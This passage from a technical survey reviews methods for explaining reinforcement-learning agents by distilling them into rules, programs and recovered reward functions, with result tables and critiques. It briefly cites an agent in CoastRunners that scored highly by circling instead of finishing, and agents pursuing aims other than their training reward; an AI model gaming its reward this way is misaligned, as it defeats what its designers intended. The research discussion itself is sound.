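5. Run the rules, add states in which they differ strongly from the agent, and fit again, as in DAgger.

The merging in step 4 turns the tree into rules, since it can join regions from distant branches. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, it reduced a tree of depth 3 to two rules. One formula applies if any of three oblique conditions holds, and the other applies otherwise. ORCAID's rules never conflict, because exactly one applies in each state.

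Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees, RuleFit, and Cubist, whose rules also end in linear formulas but test one feature per condition. All four used the same sampling method and a DAgger loop. Each cell below gives three figures for the student: its return as a percentage of the agent's, its squared error on test data (times 1,000), and its size. Size counts the coefficients in conditions and formulas, plus the conditions each rule uses. The results are averages over nine runs, and errors can be compared only within a row.

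| Task | ORCAID | Tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 | 82 / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 | 60 / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 | 79 / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 | 78 / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 | 7 / 43 / 94 |
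| Reacher (robot arm) | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 | 42 / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 | 87 / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 | 85 / 77 / 287 |
| Half-cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 | 46 / 81 / 721 |

ORCAID's main advantage is that its models are small. Cubist's were always larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. RuleFit's were smaller than ORCAID's in six of the nine tasks, but usually had much lower returns, though on the hopper RuleFit came close to ORCAID's return with a model well under half the size. Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID in seven tasks and tied in one, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that ORCAID represents the agents more accurately than the alternatives. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist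 had the same error but very different returns, because small deviations there can topple the poles.

The comparison with trees exaggerates the difference in size. For each leaf, it counts the leaf's depth and every feature of the state, so a test near the root is counted again for each leaf below it. The lunar-lander tree has a reported size of 4,099, thirteen times ORCAID's 316, but it must have only roughly 190 to 260 leaves. Storing its tests and outputs would take at most about 1,050 numbers, which is about three times ORCAID's size. The other evidence on readability is ratings by language models, which mostly favoured ORCAID.

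### Regions around centre points

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) also uses local linear formulas, but defines each region by a centre. A state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, so the regions form a Voronoi diagram.

The algorithm starts with one region and trains its formula on the agent's actions. It periodically goes through the agent's latest episode and adds a region when an existing region's average error is too high and the current state is far enough from that region's centre. The current state becomes the centre of the new region. The algorithm also merges neighbouring regions whose formulas have nearly the same coefficients. Towards the end, it keeps the regions fixed and only trains the formulas.

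One test task was to cross a square to a goal in the corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. The 85 students, each run for 1,000 episodes, had an average return of 12.7, compared with the agent's 16.6. In 11,067 of the 85,000 episodes, the return was unusually low, averaging −8.0. The student shown in detail has 13 regions, and some of its formulas lead into the pit. On Mountain Car, 40 students averaged 93.53 and the agent 93.48, a difference far smaller than the spread between the students' episodes. The student shown for this task has 32 regions.

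The critic-driven version from 2026, which uses the agent's critic to decide where to add regions, works from a fixed set of recorded episodes. On Mountain Car, it used 5.8 regions on average and earned 90.8, compared with the agent's 93.7. One student had only three regions, which Deproost and colleagues interpret in full. In the middle region, where the car starts, the force is

−1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

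At position −0.5, for example, the car pushes left unless it is moving right faster than about 0.016. It pushes right when it is high on the left slope, and always pushes right with full force in the region nearest the goal. Together, the three formulas describe how the car rocks back and forth to gather speed.

These regions are hard to describe in words, as Deproost and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper. To find where a region ends, a person needs the centres of all its neighbours. With ordinary straight-line distance, each border lies halfway between two centres and is an oblique test, so a region with ten neighbours needs ten such tests joined by "and". ORCAID states its conditions explicitly and simplifies them. On the lunar lander, the critic-driven students' 56 regions take about 1,450 numbers for centres and formulas, compared with ORCAID's size of 316. The critic-driven students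 kept slightly more of the return, but the two methods started from different agents.

### Finding and repairing faults

Rules that cover only part of the behaviour can still help to test the agent. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) look for cases where an agent has learned the right action in one situation but fails to apply it in equivalent ones. Their method, LEGIBLE, records 600 episodes and runs the covering algorithm RIPPER separately for each action. Positive rules describe when the agent takes the action, and negative rules describe when it avoids the action, meaning that the action has the lowest Q-value. LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of states.

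People then specify symmetries of the task. In Pac-Man, for example, a valid rule about going north should become a valid rule about going east after a quarter turn. LEGIBLE generates the turned rules and uses them to constrain the agent as it runs. If the positive rules that apply agree on one action, the agent has to take it. If they conflict or none applies, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. A significant rise in return shows that the agent has a fault.

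One such rule was that Pac-Man should not go north if there was a wall there and no food in that direction. The agent followed this rule for north but had not fully learned the equivalent for other directions, and enforcing all four versions raised its return. Across six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the generated rule sets revealed a fault, compared with at most 4% of random rule sets. In five driving tasks, 5% to 16% of the generated rule sets revealed a fault, but random rule sets did better in three of the tasks. Some of these findings are probably due to chance, because the significance threshold was 5% and there were often around 100 tests per agent.

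Tappler and colleagues then combined the helpful rule sets, adding each one only if it raised the return further. The table shows results for five of the eleven tasks, averaged over five agents.

| Task | Agent | Agent trained twice as long | Agent with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
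| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Most of the gains are many times larger than the uncertainty in the averages, so chance cannot explain them. The mined rule describes what the agent does, but the turned versions that repair the agent describe what it should do and sometimes doesn't, so they don't explain its behaviour.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the same idea to ORCAID's rules by mirroring their conditions, and used a statistical test designed for many comparisons. On the lunar lander, enforcing mirrored rules raised the return by up to 8.2%. A student with a single split was often enough to find a fault in the swimmer or hopper agent, so a rough copy of an agent can be useful for testing even if it is a poor replacement.

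### Fuzzy and logical rules

In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be partly true. A battery at 6 units might count as 70% low, and the output is a blend of all the rules that partly apply. This avoids sudden jumps between rules, but no single rule accounts for the action. Gevaert, Peck and Saeys distilled trained agents into fuzzy rules, as did Huang et al. and Nageshrao et al. Hein, Udluft and Runkler instead trained fuzzy controllers directly with evolutionary methods.

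First-order logic rules contain variables that stand for objects. The Mario rules refer to fixed squares, so a coin one square further away needs another rule. The first-order rule "if there is a red coin to the right, go right" could cover every case. Most work on such rules trains them directly. This includes relational reinforcement learning, where designers define the concepts in advance, and neural logic reinforcement learning, where a network encodes the rules. NUDGE, by Delfosse and colleagues, is a mixed case because a trained agent guides the search for candidate rules and reinforcement learning then sets their weights. Coppens and colleagues warn that badly chosen concepts can prevent a relational agent from learning any good policy. In distillation, badly chosen concepts would harm only the explanation, because the network has already learned without them.

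## Programs

A decision tree or a rule list maps the current state to an action. A program can also store past observations, calculate with them, and repeat a step until a condition holds.

The battery robot without a gauge sees only its cell number, so a tree must give a single action for cell 5, and the robot either pushes forever or never pushes. In cell 3, the tree cannot distinguish the trip out from the trip home. Adding the last action to the inputs would let it distinguish the trips but not count the pushes. A one-line program reproduces the whole loop: go right until cell 5, go right 5 more times, go left until cell 0, and start again. The Moore machine for this robot needed seven states. With a battery that allowed 50 pushes, the machine would need 52 states, while the program would only need the number of pushes changed.

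### Languages and sketches

There are too many possible Python programs to search through them all. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language made for one kind of task. The language has numbers, variables, basic operators such as addition, and two operations on the record of past observations. *Peek* reads a single observation, such as the latest or the one before it. *Fold* combines several into one value, for example by adding them up.

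This still allows far too many programs, so the user also supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which expressions may appear and how they fit together. For a racing car, the sketch allows only PID controllers and if-then-else statements that choose between them. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard engineering formula for keeping a sensor reading near a target:

output = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of target − reading over the last five readings) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

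A PID controller's proportional term corrects the current error, its integral term corrects an error that persists, and its derivative term resists sudden changes. The search has to find the constants, the sensors and the conditions for switching between controllers. The program sketch allows only PID controllers, so the result will be a set of them whatever the network does.

### Neurally directed program search

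Verma and colleagues' neurally directed program search (NDPS) uses a trained network to guide the search. It measures the distance between a program and the network by summing the differences between their outputs over a set of recorded histories.

1. Run the network for one lap and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch and imitate the network closely. Run each, and start from the one with the highest return.
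3. Run the current program for a lap. Look up what the network would have done at each step, and add this to the record.
4. Make templates that resemble the current program: replace its constants with unknowns, delete some parts, and regrow them by the rules of the sketch. Try shorter templates first.
5. For each template, find the constants that bring it closest to the network on the whole record. Keep the closest program.
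6. Run this program. If its return is higher than the previous program's, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and output the previous program.

Step 3 uses the same remedy as DAgger. In step 5, NDPS mostly uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the constants and uses it to choose which values to try next. The distance guides the search, but the return determines when it ends, so NDPS can reject a program for earning a lower return even if it is closer to the network.

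Verma and colleagues tested NDPS on two tracks in TORCS, a racing simulator. When they removed the sketch or step 3, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish a lap on either track. When they removed the network instead, it found one only for the easier track, CG-Speedway, and that program took 127 seconds per lap, compared with 62 for NDPS.

### Reading a driving program

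This is the acceleration program for the harder track, Aalborg, rewritten so that the formula appears only once:

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
otherwise:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 * (target - latest RPM)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - latest RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four lines set a higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The next line makes the car accelerate when the engine is below its target speed and ease off when it is above. The sum has little effect because its constant is so small.

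The last line has by far the largest constant. Being on the centre line adds only about 0.16 to the acceleration, and a rise in engine speed of about 0.003 in one step cancels this, so the program mainly keeps the engine speed steady. A version of NDPS that could not use if-statements was only six seconds slower per lap on Aalborg, which also suggests that the switch between targets matters little.

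The car has 29 sensors, and this program uses two of them. The steering program is a single PID formula that uses only TrackPos, with a target of zero. Neither program uses the car's speed or any information about the road ahead.

The network completed a lap in 54.3 seconds on CG-Speedway and 109.7 on Aalborg, while the programs took 61.6 and 158.9. Its steering actions varied about four times as much as theirs. Verma and colleagues report lap times and rewards but not how closely the programs' actions matched the network's, so their fidelity is unknown. The gap in lap times suggests it was low, at least on Aalborg.

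The programs were more robust than the network. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the network always crashed and the programs always finished. Verma and colleagues also blocked the two sensors that the programs depend on, each with a probability of 50% at any moment. The network then crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway and 71 on Aalborg, while the programs covered 1,976 and 1,477 metres. They also proved bounds on the programs' outputs.

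### PROPEL

NDPS copies a fixed network, which may behave in ways that no program in the sketch can match. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with PROPEL, which keeps adjusting the teacher to what a program can express. Each round has two steps:

1. **Update.** Add the output of a new neural network, scaled down by a factor λ, to the output of the current program. Hold the program fixed and train the network by gradient steps, so that the combination earns a higher return.
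2. **Projection.** Fit a new program to the combined policy, using imitation with DAgger-style corrections.

The network is needed because nobody can compute a useful gradient for a program whose structure changes in discrete steps. Verma and colleagues prove that errors in the projection do not build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost function is convex over the space of combined policies, an assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly in a racing game.

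They tested one version that produces programs and another that produces regression trees. The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs. "Crash" means the car failed to finish a lap in more than half of the runs.

| Track | Network | NDPS | PROPEL, program | VIPER | PROPEL, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 | 108.3 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 78.3 |
| E-Road | 89.7 | 126.8 | 119.2 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
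| Aalborg | 101.1 | 163.3 | 147.3 | 110.6 | 109.8 |
| Ruudskogen | Crash | Crash | 124.6 | Crash | 118.8 |
| Alpine-2 | Crash | Crash | 256.6 | Crash | 236.0 |

PROPEL's programs drove faster than those of NDPS on every track, and its trees drove faster than VIPER's. Its trees also drove faster than its programs on all five tracks, even though the programs were written in a more expressive language.

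The results on the last two tracks depend heavily on each method's starting point. NDPS and VIPER copied a network that had failed to learn these tracks, while PROPEL started from a hand-written PID controller that was slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from the network instead, both of its versions crashed on these tracks as often as the network did.

PROPEL trains a readable controller, but it explains an existing agent less well than NDPS does because its teacher is never an independent agent. By the last round, the teacher is the previous program plus a small correction.

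### Trees and formulas as code

Another way to get a program is to fit a tree and translate it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called INTERPRETER. The method discards features that never change, and fits trees whose tests use either one feature or the difference between two. The difference between two coordinates is a distance, so these tests are easier to read than the weighted sums in most oblique trees. INTERPRETER then writes the best tree as nested if-else statements in Python. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the agents on six of eight Atari games. They could not match the agent on Tennis, and they failed to control two of the simulated walking robots.

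The translation adds no loops or memory, but it makes the policy easy to edit. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent collected divers but did not bring them to the surface, because the game gave no reward for it. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the program that made the submarine go up if it had a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the program did well until the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. They fixed this by replacing one variable name.

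Both edits repair the program but leave the agent unchanged. The Pong test also does not prove that the network relied on the opponent, because the two features are so closely correlated that a tree could pick either one. Running the network itself against an opponent that stands still would help test whether it did.

Kohler and colleagues also distilled a policy whose true rule they knew, a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize that applies 27, 35 and 54 units after 39, 45 and 80 days. The program gave the same doses with 100% fidelity on the tested states, but it selects them using tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. An agronomist found the choice of features sensible, but a reader of the program would not learn that the expert follows a calendar.

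A *formula policy* computes the action from a single expression without branches, as the steering program from NDPS does. For the battery robot with a gauge, the formula "battery − 5.5" is enough, with a positive result meaning right and a negative one meaning left. Other methods search a much wider range of expressions. Kohler and colleagues describe INSIGHT, a method by Luo and others that learns polynomials for Atari games and has a language model explain them. They suspect that the explanations come from what the language model already knows about the games, because the polynomials are hard to understand. A formula is short, but if every feature appears in several terms, a person can't tell which of them decided an action.

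*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) translates different kinds of student into code to compare their readability.

### Do programs generalise better?

The results on unseen tracks led to a common claim that programs generalise better than networks. PROPEL's experiments seem to support it, but partly because the network never learned two of the five training tracks. Training on each track and testing on the other four gives 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs finished in most runs for 10 of them, its trees for 5 and the network for 2. Without the 8 combinations that start from the two tracks the network never learned, the counts are 5, 3 and 2 out of 12.

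Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated several such comparisons with changes to how they trained the networks. For TORCS, they suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward at each step is

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the reward for progress and so makes the network more cautious. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The first three rows are for training on CG-Speedway and the last three for training on Aalborg.

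| Track | NDPS | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 (unseen) | 1:40 | Crash | 1:48 |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | Crash | 1:54 |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | 3:16 | Crash | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | Crash | 2:46 |

The cautious networks could finish unseen tracks, and after training on Aalborg they were faster than the program. However, they were hard to train, and only 13 of 30 learned CG-Speedway and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Of the 13 that learned CG-Speedway, about three-quarters could also finish CG Track 2 and about two-thirds could finish E-Road. All 4 that learned Aalborg finished both of their new tracks.

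The second comparison used Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Trivedi and others had earlier trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. The programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while one of the networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. Each entry in the table below gives the score on the small grid, then the score on the large one, with 1 as the maximum.

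| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Small network, limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

When given the same inputs, the network did at least as well as the program on every task. In the maze, an agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works on a grid of any size.

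The third task was to get out of a parking space, with tighter spaces in the test than in training. The programs here were state machines that switch between driving modes. Two of the 30 programs escaped from all 100 test positions, while none of the 15 networks did. Both usually failed in the test, though, and the networks' average success rate was slightly higher than the programs' (18% against 16%). In training it was far higher (86% against 26%).

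Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not show what programs are good for. They propose tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues, which are hard for networks to learn. In their example, a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a breadth-first search program that solved every maze tested, while a recurrent network scored about 0.1. But this comparison has the same flaw as the ones they criticise, because they posed the task for an agent that senses only nearby cells, while the winning program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position.

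The dispute matters less for explanation than it seems, because a faithful student should also fail where the agent does. On E-Road, the NDPS program completed a lap but the original network crashed after 1.9 kilometres, so anyone using the program to predict the network's behaviour there would have been wrong.

### Training programs without a teacher

Copying a network may be unnecessary if the aim is a good program. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs directly by gradient descent. Wherever the grammar allows either an action or another if-statement, the method keeps both and learns a probability for each. It also softens every condition, as in a soft tree. The result is a blend of many programs.

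An earlier method, π-PRL, picks the most probable program from such a blend after training, which can make the policy much worse. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the return fell from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. DiPRL penalizes the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, so that the blend is nearly a single program by the end of training. The table compares DiPRL's programs with a network and with VIPER trees distilled from that network, with results averaged over three training runs.

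| Task | Network | VIPER | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Mountain Car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant in a maze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

Distillation did better than direct training on Acrobot and Mountain Car but worse on the last four tasks. On the last two, the network itself had failed, so distillation had no good policy to copy. DiPRL's oblique conditions probably explain part of the difference on the lunar lander. DiPRL's language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand its programs.

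The cart-pole program consists of a single condition. It pushes left if

0.31x + 2.1v + 6.6θ + 2.3ω < −0.16

and right otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The oblique tree that Engelhardt and colleagues distilled for this task has the same form, but it gives v a small negative weight and puts far more weight on θ relative to ω. Both solve the task.

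*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), by the same researchers, presents ProRL, which applies programs to job-shop scheduling, the problem of deciding the order in which machines process the parts of many jobs. At each moment, the program chooses between five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". The program's conditions are weighted sums of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. ProRL changes the structure of the program at random, tunes the constants by Bayesian optimisation, and keeps the best result.

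In 16 groups of standard problems, ProRL's schedules took between 1% and 16% longer than the best known ones. A network that chose between the same five rules did worse in every group, even when ProRL trained for only 100 episodes and the network for 10,000. But the best version of GM, a neural scheduler that generates complete schedules, beat ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups. ProRL trains a new program for each problem, so it does not produce one readable strategy for scheduling in general.

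### Programs written by language models

Language models can write policies in ordinary Python, so researchers don't need to design a language by hand. The models are worse at choosing numerical constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) therefore uses the model to write the structure and a numerical optimiser to set the constants. Steps 4 and 5 of NDPS divide the work in the same way.

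Most of this work searches for programs that earn a high return, not programs that imitate an agent. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a language model proposes programs for controlling a metal-rolling process, and a simulator scores them. *Code to Control* (2026) also shows the model recorded trajectories, but the aim is still to earn more reward. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the idea to games with several players. The model can read the source code of its opponents' policies and writes a program to beat them. If prompted, it also adds comments that describe the program's strategy.

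*Pixel Code Policy* (2026) is closer to distillation. A coding agent receives a few dozen demonstrations of a robot task, such as folding a garment, and writes a program that maps camera images to movements. The agent fits the program's constants, such as colour thresholds, on some of the demonstrations, checks whether the program reproduces the others, and then revises the code.

The same procedure could work with a trained network as the demonstrator, and the network could also label the states that the program reaches, as in DAgger. The main risk is the one Kohler and colleagues raised about INSIGHT. A language model trained on a lot of text about Pong may write a program that plays Pong well instead of one that plays as this agent does, and add comments that make the program look like an explanation. A high score would not rule this out. Checking the program against recordings withheld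 from the model would help, especially recordings of situations in which the agent plays badly.

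## Recovering the reward the agent seems to pursue

A program can reproduce the battery robot's loop without showing what the loop is for. If someone moved the charger to cell 2, the instruction "go left until cell 0" would not help predict how a robot with the same aim would adapt. A reward function describes the aim separately from the route, so we can work out a new route from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the reward function is also usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than the policy.

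The people who trained an agent know which reward they used, but the agent may not pursue that reward outside the situations it was trained in. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the reward in those situations. For example, the wall-following tree that Marton and colleagues trained got stuck when they moved the goal. It was rewarded for reaching the goal, but a reward for following the wall describes its behaviour better. The training reward can also differ from what the designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the game CoastRunners, in which an agent got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

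### From behaviour to reward

The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is optimal and looks for a reward that its behaviour maximises. A single mistake by the agent can then rule out the true reward. Many later methods use the *maximum-entropy* model, in which the agent only favours trajectories with high rewards. In a deterministic environment,

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

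where ∝ means "is proportional to". If chance affects the transitions, their probabilities multiply the right-hand side.

Suppose the reward for each of the robot's pushes is 1. Ignoring discounting, a trip with five pushes is then e, or about 2.7, times as probable as a trip with four. If the reward is 10, it is about 22,000 times as probable. Because the robot always pushes five times, the fit keeps improving as the reward grows. The size of the reward therefore reflects how consistently the agent behaves rather than how strongly it prefers pushing.

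The fitting algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. It raises the reward for steps the agent takes more often than the model predicts, and lowers it for steps the agent takes less often. Calculating the model's predictions requires summing over all possible trajectories, which is impractical in large tasks.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this sum by training two models against each other. One is a novice policy π, which starts untrained. The other is a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a step came from the agent and not from the novice:

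D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here s′ is the next state, π(a|s) is the novice's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is a function to be learned. The method, AIRL, works as follows:

1. Record the agent's trajectories.
2. Run the novice and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust f so that D is high for the agent's steps and low for the novice's.
4. Train the novice by reinforcement learning with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
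5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

If the novice comes to match the agent perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so D is 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp f to equal π(a|s), so f is just the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities. That is the policy in another notation, and it does not separate the aim from the route. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

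The function g is kept as the reward, while h is meant to absorb the value of being in a state, which depends on the environment as well as the agent's aim. An earlier method, GAIL, also trains a policy against a discriminator but lacks this structure, so it copies the agent's behaviour without recovering a reward.

### A recovered reward for a news summariser

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used AIRL to explain a trained agent. They tested it on one task, summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The agent was a recurrent network that chose one word at a time. Its training reward was the ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person.

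Xie and colleagues first trained the agent on about 287,000 articles, then trained a novice with the same architecture against a discriminator. Finally, they ran the agent's summaries through the discriminator and averaged the rewards by type of word. Both g and h were neural networks, so only these averages are readable, not the reward function itself.

Possessive wh-pronouns, such as "whose", had the highest average reward, followed by possessive pronouns, superlative adverbs and determiners. Xie and colleagues conclude that the agent prefers pronouns to nouns. They also used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated, to measure how strongly the reward depended on three properties of a word. The score was 0.42 for how often the word appeared in the agent's summaries, 0.24 for its length and 0.20 for its part of speech.

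A recovered reward is faithful if a new policy trained on it behaves like the agent. The result was poor by this standard. The agent scored 42.8 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and the novice trained on the recovered reward scored 14.2. The fault may lie in the reward or in the novice's training, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the reward explains the agent. When the novice is this weak, a high reward for "whose" may only mean that the novice seldom used the word properly. Xie and colleagues knew the training reward but did not compare the recovered reward with it. Averages by part of speech could not have revealed the training reward, because ROUGE depends on the words in the human summary.

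### Rewards that people can read

A reward can also have a readable form from the start. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it is a weighted sum of known features. For the robot, this could be

reward = w₁ × (push in cell 5) + w₂ × (flat battery away from cell 0)

With such a reward, the maximum-entropy fit is complete when the model predicts the same average count of each feature as in the agent's trajectories. The robot's battery never runs flat in those trajectories, but the model always gives a flat battery some probability. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering w₂, so the recovered reward includes a large penalty for a flat battery.

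A tree could express the same reward as a series of tests with a number at each leaf. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use code instead in *GRACE*. A language model proposes reward functions as short programs, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit the expert's trajectories. In tests on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks, they report that policies trained on these rewards compared well with imitation learning and with training on the true reward. People can inspect and run the code, but as with policies written by language models, it may reflect what is usual for such a task rather than this agent's behaviour.

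### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that behaviour doesn't determine the reward, even with unlimited data. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already treated this as the central difficulty. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all policies have the same return and all are optimal, including the agent's.

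The maximum-entropy model excludes this case, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. In that model, an agent with a constant reward has no reason to favour any action and would act at random, at least in a task that never ends. But many other rewards remain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

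r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. This is called *potential-based shaping*. When the discounted rewards are added up, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only −Φ of the starting state is left. The potential has to be zero where an episode ends. Every policy's return from that starting state therefore changes by the same amount. Without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and multiplying by a positive constant are the only changes that are always safe.

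For the battery robot, Φ is the battery level and γ is 0.99. The table compares the true reward with the shaped reward and with a third that adds a penalty of 100 for running flat.

| Step | True reward | With penalty | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move along the corridor | 0 | 0 | −1.14 to −1.01 |
| Push in cell 5 (on the loop) | 1 | 1 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Arrival at the charger with the last unit | 0 | 0 | 13.85 |
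| Move that leaves the battery flat away from cell 0 | 0 | −100 | −1 |

All three rewards lead to the same loop, but a person who read the shaped reward would probably conclude that the robot's goal is to recharge and that pushing is a slightly undesirable step toward it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined. If the agent always acts optimally, then for any assignment of values to states, some reward gives the agent's actions those values and all other actions lower ones. If the agent instead chooses better actions with higher probability, as in the maximum-entropy model, one can also infer from its probabilities how much better they are. The only changes to the reward that then preserve the policy are shaping and moving reward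 between the possible outcomes of the same action. Recorded trajectories determine less than the full policy does, because in states that an optimal agent never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make going there worthwhile.

Knowing an agent's Q-values would remove the ambiguity due to reward shaping, because the reward for a step equals the Q-value of the action minus the discounted value of the next state. When the robot pushes with 6 units left, this gives 32.4 − 0.99 × 31.7, or about 1, which is the correct reward. However, a critic learns its Q-values from the training reward, so an accurate critic would only give that reward back, even if the policy had picked up a different aim.

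The ambiguity is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, but not for predicting behaviour in a different one. Suppose someone disconnects the robot's charger, so that cell 0 is still a safe place to stop but no longer adds charge. A robot newly trained on the true reward would push ten times and let its battery run flat in cell 5. A robot newly trained on the reward with the penalty would push five times and return to cell 0. The original network, without retraining, would also turn back at 5 units. The reward with the penalty therefore predicts the network's behaviour better than the reward it was trained on.

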